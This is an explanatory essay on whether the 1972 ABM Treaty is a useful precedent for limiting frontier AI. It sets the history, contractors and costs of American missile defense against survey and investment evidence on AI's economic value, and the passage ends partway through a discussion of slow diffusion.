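# Why the limits on missile defense may not carry over to AI, a general-purpose economic technology

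## The ABM Treaty and the argument about AI

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (ABM Treaty), the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to build a nationwide defense against the other's long-range nuclear missiles. The treaty lasted thirty years. Because both countries had already started work on such defenses when they signed, some people cite the treaty as proof that rival powers can agree to limit a technology central to their power. Calls in 2026 to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) have made the example more relevant.

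A common objection to comparing missile defense with AI is that the two technologies are too different. Only governments bought missile defense, while companies, workers and public services across the economy use AI. To assess that objection, it helps to know what the United States and the Soviet Union gave up in 1972 and what they got in return.

### How a defense can lead to more missiles

A long-range ballistic missile carries its warhead above the atmosphere and releases it to fall on a target thousands of kilometers away. Radars detect the incoming warhead, computers calculate its path, and an anti-ballistic missile, or interceptor, flies up to destroy it, all within a few minutes. American interceptors of the period carried their own nuclear warheads, so they did not need a direct hit.

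*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* (1966) describes how hard it was to build a missile defense. The first American design, Nike-Zeus, had a slow interceptor that had to take off while its target was still in space, where radar operators could not tell a real warhead from a light decoy. Its radars turned mechanically and could follow only a few objects at once, so an attacker could overwhelm the system by sending many objects at once. The next design, Nike-X, combined two interceptors. The long-range Spartan could reach more than 400 nautical miles from its launcher, and about a dozen batteries of them would have given the entire country some protection. The short-range Sprint could wait until the atmosphere had separated the decoys from the heavier warheads.

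McNamara nevertheless advised against using Nike-X to protect American cities from a full Soviet attack, because of its effect on deterrence. Each side relied on being able to absorb a nuclear first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. An effective American defense would have weakened the Soviet ability to retaliate, and McNamara expected the Soviet Union to be "forced to react" by enlarging its missile force.

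For example, suppose a country wants 300 warheads to reach their targets after it has suffered an attack, and its rival installs 100 interceptors that each stop one warhead. The country now needs 400 surviving warheads to get 300 through. Once it has them, the rival has paid for a defense that leaves it no better protected than before, and it has a reason to order more interceptors.

The United States was already planning new offensive missiles in response to Soviet defenses. Soviet engineers were installing interceptors around Moscow, and McNamara told Johnson that American planners had to assume similar defenses around other major Soviet cities by the early 1970s. He proposed responses including a new submarine missile and a land-based missile with three independently aimed warheads. The U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) records a September 1967 speech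 in which McNamara spoke of a nuclear "action-reaction phenomenon" and announced a smaller missile defense system against China, whose missile force was still at an early stage.

### What the two governments agreed

In the ABM Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed not to build an ABM defense of its national territory, or a base for one. The treaty let each country defend two sites, its capital and one field of silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow. The United States kept its site at a silo field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but Congress soon shut down the defenses there.

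A companion agreement to the ABM Treaty froze the American force at 1,054 ICBM silos and the Soviet force at 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Both countries also had submarine missiles. Even if every interceptor had destroyed a warhead, 100 interceptors could have done little against forces of that size.

The parties also agreed not to develop, test or deploy ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. This part of the treaty covered technologies that hardly existed yet. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed restrictions on future systems, while the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, wanted to cover every conceivable one. President Richard Nixon chose a ban that allowed research on fixed, land-based lasers. The treaty also restricted radars and testing to stop either side from giving other equipment an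 ABM role.

Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and sensors, which the treaty calls "national technical means", rather than with inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors or hide its activities from them. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* describes the ABM Treaty as the first to prohibit such interference. A joint commission dealt with ambiguous cases.

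The treaty had no end date, but either party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests". President George W. Bush, who wanted a defense against missiles from smaller states, gave that notice on December 13, 2001. The United States withdrew on June 13, 2002 (Atomic Archive, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*).

### Why both sides signed

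American missile defense was the Soviet Union's main worry in the negotiations. The historian James Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, describes Soviet negotiators seeking a treaty to limit the technologically advanced American systems, while also making demands about offensive forces that the American government would not accept. The Soviet Union's own system was disappointing. A 1970 CIA memorandum in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, reported that Moscow had scaled back its plans. The analysts thought the likely reason was that a determined attacker could saturate or exhaust the defense.

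The American government came to the idea more slowly. In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president that an ABM ban was "probably not in our interest". The administration was then proposing a twelve-site system named Safeguard, partly to trade for limits on Soviet missiles. Congress made that position hard to hold. Many members objected to the cost, doubted that the system would work, or feared an arms race, and in August 1969 the vice president had to break a Senate tie over Safeguard. By January 1971 Kissinger's own staff estimated that, against the worst Soviet threat they projected for 1979, four Safeguard sites would save only about ten more American missiles than no defense.

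Nixon was therefore offering to limit a program that he might not have been able to build. In exchange, he got a five-year freeze on Soviet offensive launchers. Cameron points out that he also needed a diplomatic success during the Vietnam War. Kissinger, by then defending the treaty, told members of Congress in June 1972 that a limit on defenses "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems". Competition continued outside the agreed limits, and the United States kept adding warheads to its existing missiles.

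Soviet missiles, a reluctant Congress and the Vietnam War explain most of this outcome. Neither government had to deal with a large civilian economy that depended on interceptors, and critics of the AI comparison point to this gap in the precedent.

### The objection in five steps

Frontier AI here means the most capable general AI models at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. Many writers regard AI as a general-purpose technology, a term that the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995). They gave three criteria:

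- Pervasiveness: many sectors of the economy use the technology.
- Potential for improvement: the technology keeps getting better after its introduction.
- Innovational complementarities: progress in the technology makes research and invention more productive in the sectors that use it.

Electricity is the usual example of a general-purpose technology. Factories, homes and railways adopted it, generators and motors improved for decades, and cheap power led manufacturers to redesign their machines and then their buildings. The term is narrower than "dual-use", which covers anything with military and civilian applications. A rocket that can launch either a satellite or a warhead is dual-use, but it does not change how most industries work.

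With these definitions, the objection runs as follows.

1. Missile defense had little civilian value.
2. Missile defense had few commercial backers.
3. Frontier AI has great civilian value and many commercial backers.
4. Civilian value and commercial backing on that scale make mutual limits between rivals much harder to reach and to keep.
5. Therefore the precedent of 1972 does not transfer to frontier AI.

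The precedent is an ABM-style limit, which is a binding, verified agreement between rival powers to forgo most of a capability both could build.

The argument depends most on step 4, which is a claim about causes. Steps 1 to 3 describe the two technologies, and anyone can check them against budgets, company accounts and economic statistics. The economic difference between the two cases does not establish step 4, because missile defense and AI also differ in how many countries can build them, how much of them satellites can observe, and what they contribute to military power. If one of those differences explains why agreement was possible in 1972, steps 1 to 3 could all be true without the economic contrast mattering much.

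There are still plausible reasons to believe step 4. A country that stops developing a useful civilian technology loses income and better services even if its rival keeps every promise. The technology's commercial constituency (the firms, investors, workers and regions that earn money from it) can press the government to refuse or abandon a limit. Violations are also easier to hide where legitimate civilian activity is widespread.

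People draw two different conclusions from this argument and do not always make clear which they mean. The strong conclusion is that no limit on frontier AI is possible, and the weak one is that the ABM Treaty is poor evidence that a limit is possible. Steps 1 to 5 support only the weak conclusion, because "much harder" does not mean impossible and there may be other precedents for a limit. Defending the strong conclusion would require showing that economic value has reliably caused limits to fail in the past, or that it must do so at the scale of AI.

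The ABM Treaty is still a counterexample to the claim that hostile powers never give up a strategic weapon they are able to develop, even if interceptors have little in common with AI models. The objection that AI is a general-purpose economic technology casts doubt only on the further inference that, because two rivals limited missile defense, two rivals could probably limit frontier AI.

### Scharre and Lamberth on arms control for AI

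Much of the material for this argument comes from the study of military AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes skeptics who think AI will be "exceptionally hard to control" because it is a general-purpose technology that comes out of the civilian sector. One article the report cites for this view says that Kissinger, who had helped negotiate the ABM Treaty, warned in 2019 that arms control for AI might not be possible. Scharre and Lamberth agree with part of this view, noting that AI's countless nonmilitary applications set it apart from landmines or missiles.

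A year later, Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave its own reasons why AI will be difficult to control: it is a general-purpose technology, it is still emerging, and outsiders cannot easily check what a piece of software does. Lamberth and Scharre argue that because a general-purpose technology is widely available, many countries would have to join an agreement. It also lacks a clear line that everyone can recognize. A ban on poison gas is easy to understand, but a pledge of "no AI" would resemble a nineteenth-century pledge to do without industrialization.

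Both difficulties come from the breadth of AI rather than from the money it earns. A government willing to give up the income might still fail to limit AI because it could not define the banned activity or persuade enough other countries to join. Scharre and Lamberth therefore support the claim that AI is hard to limit, but they offer less support for the economic explanation in step 4. In their general account of arms control, the desirability of a limit depends on the weapon's military value and the harm or instability it causes. Feasibility depends on the clarity of the rules, the means of compliance and verification, and the number of countries needed. Civilian value is not a separate factor, so this account also offers less support for the economic explanation. They count the ABM Treaty as a success, at least for a time, and credit the small number of parties and the fact that its complicated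 rules applied in peacetime.

Scharre and Lamberth also find some reason for optimism in the history of arms control. From 1868 onward, governments tried to regulate particular products of industrial chemistry and the combustion engine, including exploding bullets, poison gas, submarines and aircraft. Several of these rules collapsed in wartime. Submarine crews were supposed to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship, which exposed them to fire from even lightly armed vessels. Scharre and Lamberth think such failures came from how the weapons worked in battle. The rules could succeed without restrictions on civilian chemistry or engines. They conclude that arms control for AI is "difficult but not impossible", and that governments might agree to ban particular military uses.

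This only partly answers the objection, because a ban on a military use does not restrict the commercial technology. An ABM-style limit on frontier AI would restrict building more capable models, which is closer to restricting chemistry than to restricting poison gas. Lamberth and Scharre do consider one such measure, controlling the large quantities of specialized chips needed to train the most advanced models. They observe that these models are inherently dual-use, so the restriction would affect both commercial and military projects. But in their main example, the October 2022 export controls on AI chips for China, the United States restricted a rival while leaving its own companies free to continue.

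## Civilian value and commercial interests in missile defense

The objection begins with the claims that missile defense had little civilian value and few commercial backers. The first claim is true of the American programs of the 1960s and 1970s. The second is less accurate, because thousands of companies stood to earn money from missile defense, though all of them depended on US government orders.

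In September 1967, McNamara announced Sentinel, a system to defend against Chinese missiles. Nixon replaced it in March 1969 with Safeguard, which used much the same equipment but put the first two sites beside missile fields in North Dakota and Montana instead of near cities.

### The interceptors and their by-products

Nobody outside government had a use for Spartan or Sprint interceptor missiles, and a country that was never attacked would never fire one in defense.

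Missile defense work did produce technology that civilians could use. A month after McNamara's announcement, Aviation Week (1967) reported that Western Electric was starting pilot production of new microcircuits in Allentown, Pennsylvania, because the system needed very fast signal processing and very reliable parts. Bell Telephone Laboratories was testing a prototype computer that performed hundreds of millions of operations a minute, which the magazine described as the fastest real-time digital system known. Engineers had also developed three types of phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically instead of turning an antenna.

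Software was another by-product. Bell's engineers wrote millions of lines of code for Safeguard, and *SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System* described their methods so that other programmers could learn from them. Secrecy kept only a few of the innovations out of print.

Some of the research served other military programs instead. IDA's *DARPA TECHNICAL ACCOMPLISHMENTS* (1991) describes Project PRESS, which measured what happens when a missile's payload reenters the atmosphere. Missile defense designers needed this data, but it also helped the United States keep its own offensive missiles credible.

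The value of the civilian by-products is hard to estimate. Makers of semiconductors and computers had other demanding customers in the 1960s, including the Apollo and Minuteman missile programs, so many of the advances would probably have come anyway. The ABM Treaty also eliminated few of these by-products, because much of the research behind the microcircuits and programming methods could continue. American civilians lost almost nothing by giving up the interceptors themselves, and they saved money as taxpayers.

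### Program costs and the size of the economy

The Army's planners wanted to hold total investment in Sentinel to $5 billion, according to *SENTINEL SYSTEM*, a chapter of Bell's project history. In March 1969, Time's *THE ABM* put the likely cost at $5 billion to $10 billion over several years. Spread over five years, that cost would have been 0.1 to 0.2 percent of US output, which was then about $1 trillion a year.

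Critics expected the cost to grow. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former secretary of the Air Force, said that it would ultimately reach $400 billion, or about 40 percent of a year's output. The actual cost was more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars, according to *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi 2010). Even if the government had spent all of it in 1970, that would have been less than 1 percent of the year's output.

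Airliners are a useful comparison because they came from the same industry. AIA's *the 1968 aerospace year book* (1968), a trade association's annual survey, reports sales of nearly $2.5 billion in turbine-powered transport aircraft in 1967, about double the 1965 figure. Two years of sales at that rate would have equaled the Sentinel target. The manufacturers also had many airlines to sell to.

### Who earned money from missile defense

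The lead contractor for missile defense was Western Electric, which manufactured equipment for the Bell System, the operator of most American telephone service. Bell Laboratories did the Bell System's research. In March 1955 an Army colonel asked Bell Laboratories for an 18-month study of defenses against future air threats (Bell Laboratories, 1975). The work lasted twenty years. By 1967 Bell Laboratories was advising the Army on missile defense, engineering the overall system and supervising the subcontractors.

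Western Electric held the main contract for Safeguard. Raytheon and General Electric worked on the radars, Martin Marietta and McDonnell Douglas on the missiles, and Univac and IBM on the data-processing system. These companies relied on many suppliers, and Time wrote that more than 3,000 companies stood to profit.

Defense companies had good access to officials. Acquisition Talk's *2,072 retired top brass officers employed at defense firms, circa 1969* (2019) reproduces figures from Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat. The hundred largest defense contractors employed 2,072 retired officers who had reached at least the rank of colonel or Navy captain, 141 of them at McDonnell Douglas. The Saturday Evening Post's *50 Years Ago* (2018) revisits a 1968 article in which the physicist Ralph Lapp warned that many corporations had become mainly arms makers whose profits depended on ever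 larger government contracts. Proxmire's count and Lapp's warning help explain why opponents feared that nobody could stop Safeguard once production began, though neither was specific to missile defense.

The Army also pressed for missile defense deployment from 1960 onward, and Congress repeatedly voted money for it that the Defense Department declined to spend.

Several Soviet design bureaus stood to gain from missile defense, although they had no shareholders. Grigory Kisunko's bureau led the work on the Moscow system, and Pyotr Grushin's designed interceptors. Vladimir Chelomei, whose bureau developed long-range missiles, proposed a rival system in the early 1960s. The bureaus competed for funding and prestige, but they too had only one customer, the state.

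### Opposition from neighbors and scientists

Ten of Sentinel's fifteen planned locations were major urban areas. When the Army began selecting plots of land, some of them in desirable suburbs, residents held angry meetings. They did not want to lose the land, they feared an accidental nuclear explosion, and they thought a base would make their town a target. Critics such as the Federation of American Scientists spoke of "megaton magnets". Time reported that the protests forced the residents' representatives in Congress to take notice.

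Some opponents would have accepted a system that worked. Alvin Saperstein, a physicist at Wayne State University, told Time that he would live with an effective ABM in his own backyard. Others wanted to spend the money on cities, schools and hospitals. For these people, missile defense had negative civilian value. In February 1969 the new secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, halted Sentinel while the administration reviewed it.

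Scientists then took the argument to Congress. Committees had usually relied on government experts on weapons, but from March 6, 1969 they also heard from outside scientists, many of them critical. The opponents included all the former presidential science advisers and several people who had managed missile defense research at the Pentagon. Jerome Wiesner, one of the former advisers, called the system "untestable", partly because the 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in space. The physicist Hans Bethe was milder. According to Time, he told senators that the components were well designed and that Sprints could reasonably protect missile silos, but he doubted that Spartan could pick out real warheads among decoys.

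The White House looked for scientists who supported its position on anti-ballistic missiles (ABM). Spinardi found a memo titled "List of Scientists Who Have Unbiased Views on the ABM", in which Kissinger passed on the names of people who "probably favor the ABM".

Opposition in the Senate grew quickly. In June 1968 senators rejected a one-year delay in missile defense funds by 52 votes to 34, according to Voteview's *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 469*. On August 6, 1969, Margaret Chase Smith, a Maine Republican, proposed ending all spending on Safeguard while allowing research on other missile defenses. The Senate split 50–50, according to Voteview. The tie was enough to defeat the amendment, but Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it, according to Time's *MOVING AHEAD, NIXON STYLE*. Voteview records that a second amendment that day, which would have allowed research but barred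 deployment, lost 49 to 51, and that an attempt a year later to strike out $322.2 million for additional sites failed 47 to 52.

President Nixon seems to have done more than the contractors to save Safeguard. In March 1969 his adviser Bryce Harlow estimated that the plan would lose in the Senate by 58 to 42. Nixon made a televised speech and then lobbied senators personally, and he later boasted that probably no president had ever talked to more of them about a single issue. Spinardi's account relies on White House papers, which emphasize the president's role, so it may understate what companies did in private.

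### The lead contractor's doubts

Eight months after the tied vote, Bell Laboratories was trying to leave the program. Two senior Bell executives met Laurence Lynn, a member of Kissinger's staff, on April 9, 1970. They said that each component would meet its specifications but that Safeguard as a whole would contribute very little to its military missions. The Soviet Union could disable the defense of a missile field by destroying its radar with six to ten missiles. China could use simple decoys such as balloons to shrink the protected area to about 200 miles around each site.

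In *Contractor Doubts about Safeguard*, Kissinger (1970) told Nixon that these arguments were "potentially devastating" coming from the company in charge. Neither Kissinger nor Lynn believed they were Bell's real reason for wanting to get out. Lynn noted that the technical criticisms had been public for at least a year. He suspected that rising costs had made the contract less attractive, or that Bell had found a serious technical problem and wanted to get out first. An earlier explanation was that the work had become more management than research, and that Bell disliked the bad publicity.

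Under any of these explanations, the company with the largest role in missile defense was ready to give up the business, and it could afford to because its main income came from telephones. Other executives openly dismissed the system. Simon Ramo, vice chairman of the electronics company TRW, told Time that he could "wreck the system" with a tenth of its budget.

### Why the companies could accept the treaty

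One possible reason is that offensive missile work replaced what the companies lost. This is plausible for the defense industry as a whole, since the United States kept buying offensive missiles throughout the 1970s, but it fits the individual companies less well. Martin Marietta built Titan missiles and General Electric made reentry vehicles, but the biggest orders went to Boeing for Minuteman and to Lockheed for Poseidon, the Navy's new submarine missile. Neither Boeing nor Lockheed was among Safeguard's main contractors. The Minuteman and Poseidon programs had also begun years before the treaty, so they were not compensation for it.

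A simpler explanation is that the companies lost little business they could have counted on. Congress had approved money for only a few of Safeguard's twelve planned sites, and each request for more meant another fight. The treaty allowed the North Dakota site to go ahead. Research contracts continued, and after Safeguard ended, the Army broadened its missile defense research to guard against technological surprise.

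The Senate approved the treaty on August 3, 1972, by 88 votes to 2, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*. The two opponents were James Buckley of New York and James Allen of Alabama. Alabama had an economic interest in missile defense because the Army ran much of the program from Huntsville. But Buckley and Allen objected on moral grounds, arguing that the country was giving up an available means of defending its people. Neither senator from Montana voted against the treaty, although the state lost its Safeguard site because of it. Some contractors may have disliked the agreement, but a determined campaign by thousands of suppliers would probably have won more than two votes.

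### A constituency with one customer

The Army declared the North Dakota site fully operational on September 28, 1975. Congress almost immediately voted to close it, and the Army took it out of service in February 1976. One large radar remained in use. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1977* (1979) records that it began to supply attack warnings to the North American Air Defense Command.

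Spinardi treats this as a refutation of the idea that a "military-industrial complex" of officers and contractors drives weapons programs. Economists call it "lock-in" when a technology becomes hard to abandon because many people have invested in using it. Gasoline cars, for example, benefit from a network of filling stations, and typists who have learned one keyboard layout resist switching to another. A large government project has less of this protection. It lasts only as long as politicians and officials remain committed to it, and in 1975 Congress was no longer committed to Safeguard.

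The closure is weaker evidence than Spinardi suggests, because it came after the treaty. By 1975 the contractors had no prospect of building more sites, so they had less reason to fight the closure than in a growing program. The pressure that opponents feared might have developed if the Army had built all twelve sites.

Missile defense had many commercial backers, but they all depended on one customer. When that customer lost interest, the suppliers could not sell their interceptors to anyone else. There were also no businesses or households that used missile defense every day and would have complained about losing it.

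### How such a constituency can grow

A single customer can support a much larger industry if it keeps spending. Ronald Reagan revived missile defense in a speech on March 23, 1983, and the resulting Strategic Defense Initiative spent roughly $30 billion over the next decade. It funded research on lasers, sensors and space-based interceptors but never deployed a nationwide defense. The companies and laboratories doing this research kept their expertise while the ABM Treaty remained in force. In 2002, the year the United States left the treaty, George W. Bush's administration approved a new ground-based system.

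The current American program, Golden Dome, is far more ambitious. President Donald Trump announced it in May 2025 as a layered national defense, including interceptors in orbit. Congress has provided nearly $25 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Officials want a first working version by the summer of 2028 and the complete system by 2035. The program's director, General Michael Guetlein, puts the cost at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty years.

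The table compares these sums with US output, which was about $1 trillion in 1969 and is a little over $30 trillion in 2026.

| Program and figure | Amount | Share of one year's US output |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, likely cost in 1969 (Time) | $5–10 billion | 0.5–1% |
| Golden Dome, provided by November 2026 (DefenseScoop) | nearly $25 billion | under 0.1% |
| Golden Dome, director's estimate | $185 billion | about 0.6% |
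| Golden Dome, CBO estimate over 20 years | $1.2 trillion | about 4% |

Golden Dome is about as large relative to the economy as Sentinel was, if Guetlein's cost figure is right. The CBO's total is several times as large, but spread over two decades it would still be only about 0.2 percent of output a year.

Golden Dome already has many contractors. The Space Force has chosen Anduril, Booz Allen Hamilton, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Raytheon and others to develop prototype interceptors (Jamison, 2026, *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*). Two companies will build 36 satellites for the program under agreements worth up to $1.75 billion (Dinner, 2026, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*). *Golden Dome Tracker* (Host, 2026), an article for government contractors, says the program "could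 be worth as much as $3.6 trillion" over twenty years, which taxpayers would pay.

Contracts make a program harder to cancel, and Golden Dome's managers have signed them quickly. They had committed 90 percent of their funding by August 2026, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026). In November the deputy director, Marcia Holmes, put the figure at 100 percent at a defense forum run by the investment bank Evercore. She argued that, because of the contracts, a dispute over the next budget would not slow the work.

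That dispute shows how much the industry still depends on Congress. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion for Golden Dome through reconciliation, a special budget procedure, and only $398 million through ordinary appropriations. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Republican-led Senate appropriations committee objected that this approach "threatens" the program's success. The committee's draft bill would add $9.4 billion in ordinary funds, for a total of about $9.8 billion. The committee supports Golden Dome and objects mainly to how it would be funded, but it has also asked for an independent cost estimate.

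Guetlein warned in August that the effort would probably end unless it got more money, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*. Golden Dome's suppliers therefore face the same risk as Safeguard's did. But they may have more influence by 2035, after a decade of building satellites and interceptors. American contractors were still working on their first sites when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits in 1972.

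## The economic importance of frontier AI

Missile defense contractors had one customer, while AI companies sell to businesses, households and governments around the world. The evidence from 2026 supports step 3 of the objection, that frontier AI has great civilian value and many commercial backers. But the measured benefits are still small compared with the money companies are investing. A limit on new capability would leave existing models in use, so the economic loss would depend on how much value the next models would add.

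### Adoption and productivity

The Census Bureau regularly asks US businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 percent said yes (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*), and by late 2025 about 10 percent did. That November the bureau widened its question from AI used in producing goods and services to AI used in any business function, and the measured share jumped to about 18 percent. A year later it had reached 25 percent (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Among computing and publishing firms it is above 60 percent.

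Surveys of executives give higher figures. Between November 2025 and January 2026, researchers at three central banks and an Australian university asked nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries the same questions. They found that 69 percent of businesses used AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Part of the gap probably comes from small businesses, which use AI less and make up most US firms. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption among US firms as "widespread but shallow". The executives surveyed for that paper reported productivity gains, but the measured gains were smaller.

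Many companies use AI, but fewer see an effect on profits. For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Nearly nine in ten said that their organization regularly used AI in at least one business function, and 80 percent said that AI had improved their own productivity. Only 37 percent attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same share as in 2025. About 6 percent attributed at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and called its impact significant. These figures are respondents' own estimates, and they may miss some of the benefit, because a company that saves money with AI earns no extra profit if competition forces it to pass the savings on to customers.

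National statistics show little effect from AI so far. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), compared labor productivity in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and professional services, but the trend in each group had been fairly consistent over time. If AI were already transforming the most exposed industries, they should have pulled further ahead. One possible reason they have not is that speeding up a single task, which is what experiments with AI usually measure, may not raise a whole company's productivity by as much. A programmer who writes code 10 percent faster does not make the company 10 percent more productive if the code then waits a week for testing.

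*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the effect on national productivity has been small. US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but most of the increase seems to have started before generative AI spread. The economist Alex Imas now reads the data differently. Imas had written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026) that the gains were not visible in aggregate statistics, but changed position in March after a large upward revision to the figures.

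Carollo and colleagues nevertheless expect large and lasting gains, because they think AI appears to meet all three criteria for a general-purpose technology, and such technologies raise productivity for many years. This supports step 3 more as a claim about the future than as a description of 2026.

### Investment, revenue and stock prices

Spending on AI far exceeds its measured benefits. Companies worldwide will make more than $1 trillion in AI-related capital investments in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported by Lichtenberg. In the United States, annual investment in AI hardware is $697 billion higher than in 2022, an increase equal to 2.1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). By comparison, the Sentinel missile defense system would have cost 0.1 to 0.2 percent of GDP a year. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan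 Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at 0.4 percent of GDP.

This investment is helping the American economy grow. GDP rose at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026), which credits AI investment and software as well as consumer spending. The government's first estimate for the quarter was 3.4 percent. In that estimate, business investment grew at a rate of 12.7 percent and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 percent, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026).

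The investment figures overstate what AI adds to American output, because GDP counts only domestic production. If a company in Virginia buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million for imports. The economist James Hamilton made this point in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), calling the net contribution of AI spending "more modest". Soto and colleagues tried to measure that contribution by adding up investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment and adjusting for trade. From 2025 to early 2026, these categories contributed meaningfully to growth, but imports offset much of the investment in some quarters.

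AI has also drawn workers and materials away from other projects. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, writes that businesses in several parts of the country cannot find enough construction workers, and that investment in structures other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025. Construction jobs tied to data centers last only until the buildings are finished, but Goldman estimates that they have risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the wider trend in construction.

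Revenue is growing rapidly at the companies that develop AI models. Carollo and colleagues found that these companies now account for "a noticeable fraction" of the software industry's gross output. About a fifth of the respondents to McKinsey's survey said that operating costs, including the fees they pay to use models, had constrained their use of AI. Most still planned to invest more.

Investors are betting on much larger profits to come. Nvidia, which designs AI chips, accounted for more than 15 percent of the gains in US stocks in 2025, according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin 2026), an article about Stanford University's long-running study of AI. The Stanford study still concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way". Baker thinks rising share prices have also encouraged households to spend more, and that the economy is vulnerable if the AI boom turns out to be a bubble. Many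 people who have never bought an AI product therefore have money at stake, through their jobs or savings.

Chinese companies are investing heavily too. In February 2025 the internet company Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. Chinese developers also produce many of the open models, which anyone can download and run. In March 2026, fewer than 6 percent of American consumers who used AI chose open models of any origin, according to polling that Carollo and colleagues cite, but the models' market share was growing quickly on some platforms that serve heavy users.

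### Taxes, administration and intelligence

AI could also increase state capacity, a government's ability to raise revenue, gather information, run programs and fight wars. American governments at all levels collect about a quarter of national output in taxes. If AI raised annual output by 1 percent, or about $300 billion, they could expect roughly $75 billion more in revenue each year. The gain would be smaller if AI shifted income from workers to companies, because the federal government raises most of its money from taxes on personal income and payrolls.

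Officials could also use AI in their own work. A tax office could check more returns against other records, and an intelligence agency could translate and sort messages that its staff would never have time to read. Both could start with existing models.

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that AI is changing the basis of economic power. In the past, a country's influence rested on its wealth and population. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country can turn capital into labor by buying chips to run more of them. Its power would then depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has. The three also warn that AI surveillance could help a totalitarian government stay in power permanently.

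Hendrycks and colleagues base this forecast on reasoning rather than economic data, and current data gives it little support. Tabarrok reports that in a Census survey from late 2025 and early 2026, 95.7 percent of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment. If AI agents were already replacing much of the workforce, more businesses would have reported a change. But governments may act on the forecast anyway, because a country that waited for proof could fall behind in building data centers and securing chips.

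The Chinese government has made the spread of AI national policy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets of more than 70 percent penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The Census Bureau's figure of 25 percent measures something different, so it can't be compared with these targets to determine which country is ahead.

### AI in use and the next advance

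If the United States and China agreed to stop developing more capable models, a hospital that uses AI to transcribe doctors' notes could keep doing so, and others could still adopt the same software. Each country would lose only the additional benefits of better models.

Most of the measured benefits come from AI already in use. Under a cap on new capability, the 75 percent of businesses that don't use AI could still adopt existing products, and software companies could build more products on the same models. Developers might also make the models cheaper to run, depending on the terms of the agreement. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year.

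Investment is harder to divide because AI companies use data centers to experiment with new methods, train new models and run finished models for customers. A cap would remove the need for much of the experimentation and training, but customer demand could keep growing. The same applies to the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues about chips, since a country under a cap could still buy more chips and run more copies of the models it had.

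Share prices depend more on future models, because investors are paying for profits that companies have not yet earned. An AI company's next model may also be worth more to the company than to the country. If customers switch to whichever company has the best model, a small improvement can be worth billions of dollars to that company while adding little to national output.

### The argument for slow diffusion

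The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most of AI's economic value will arrive slowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor that writes part of the program. Early users then learn what the products can do. Finally, organizations, professions and laws change to make full use of them. Each stage has its own speed limits, so faster research does not necessarily speed up the later stages.

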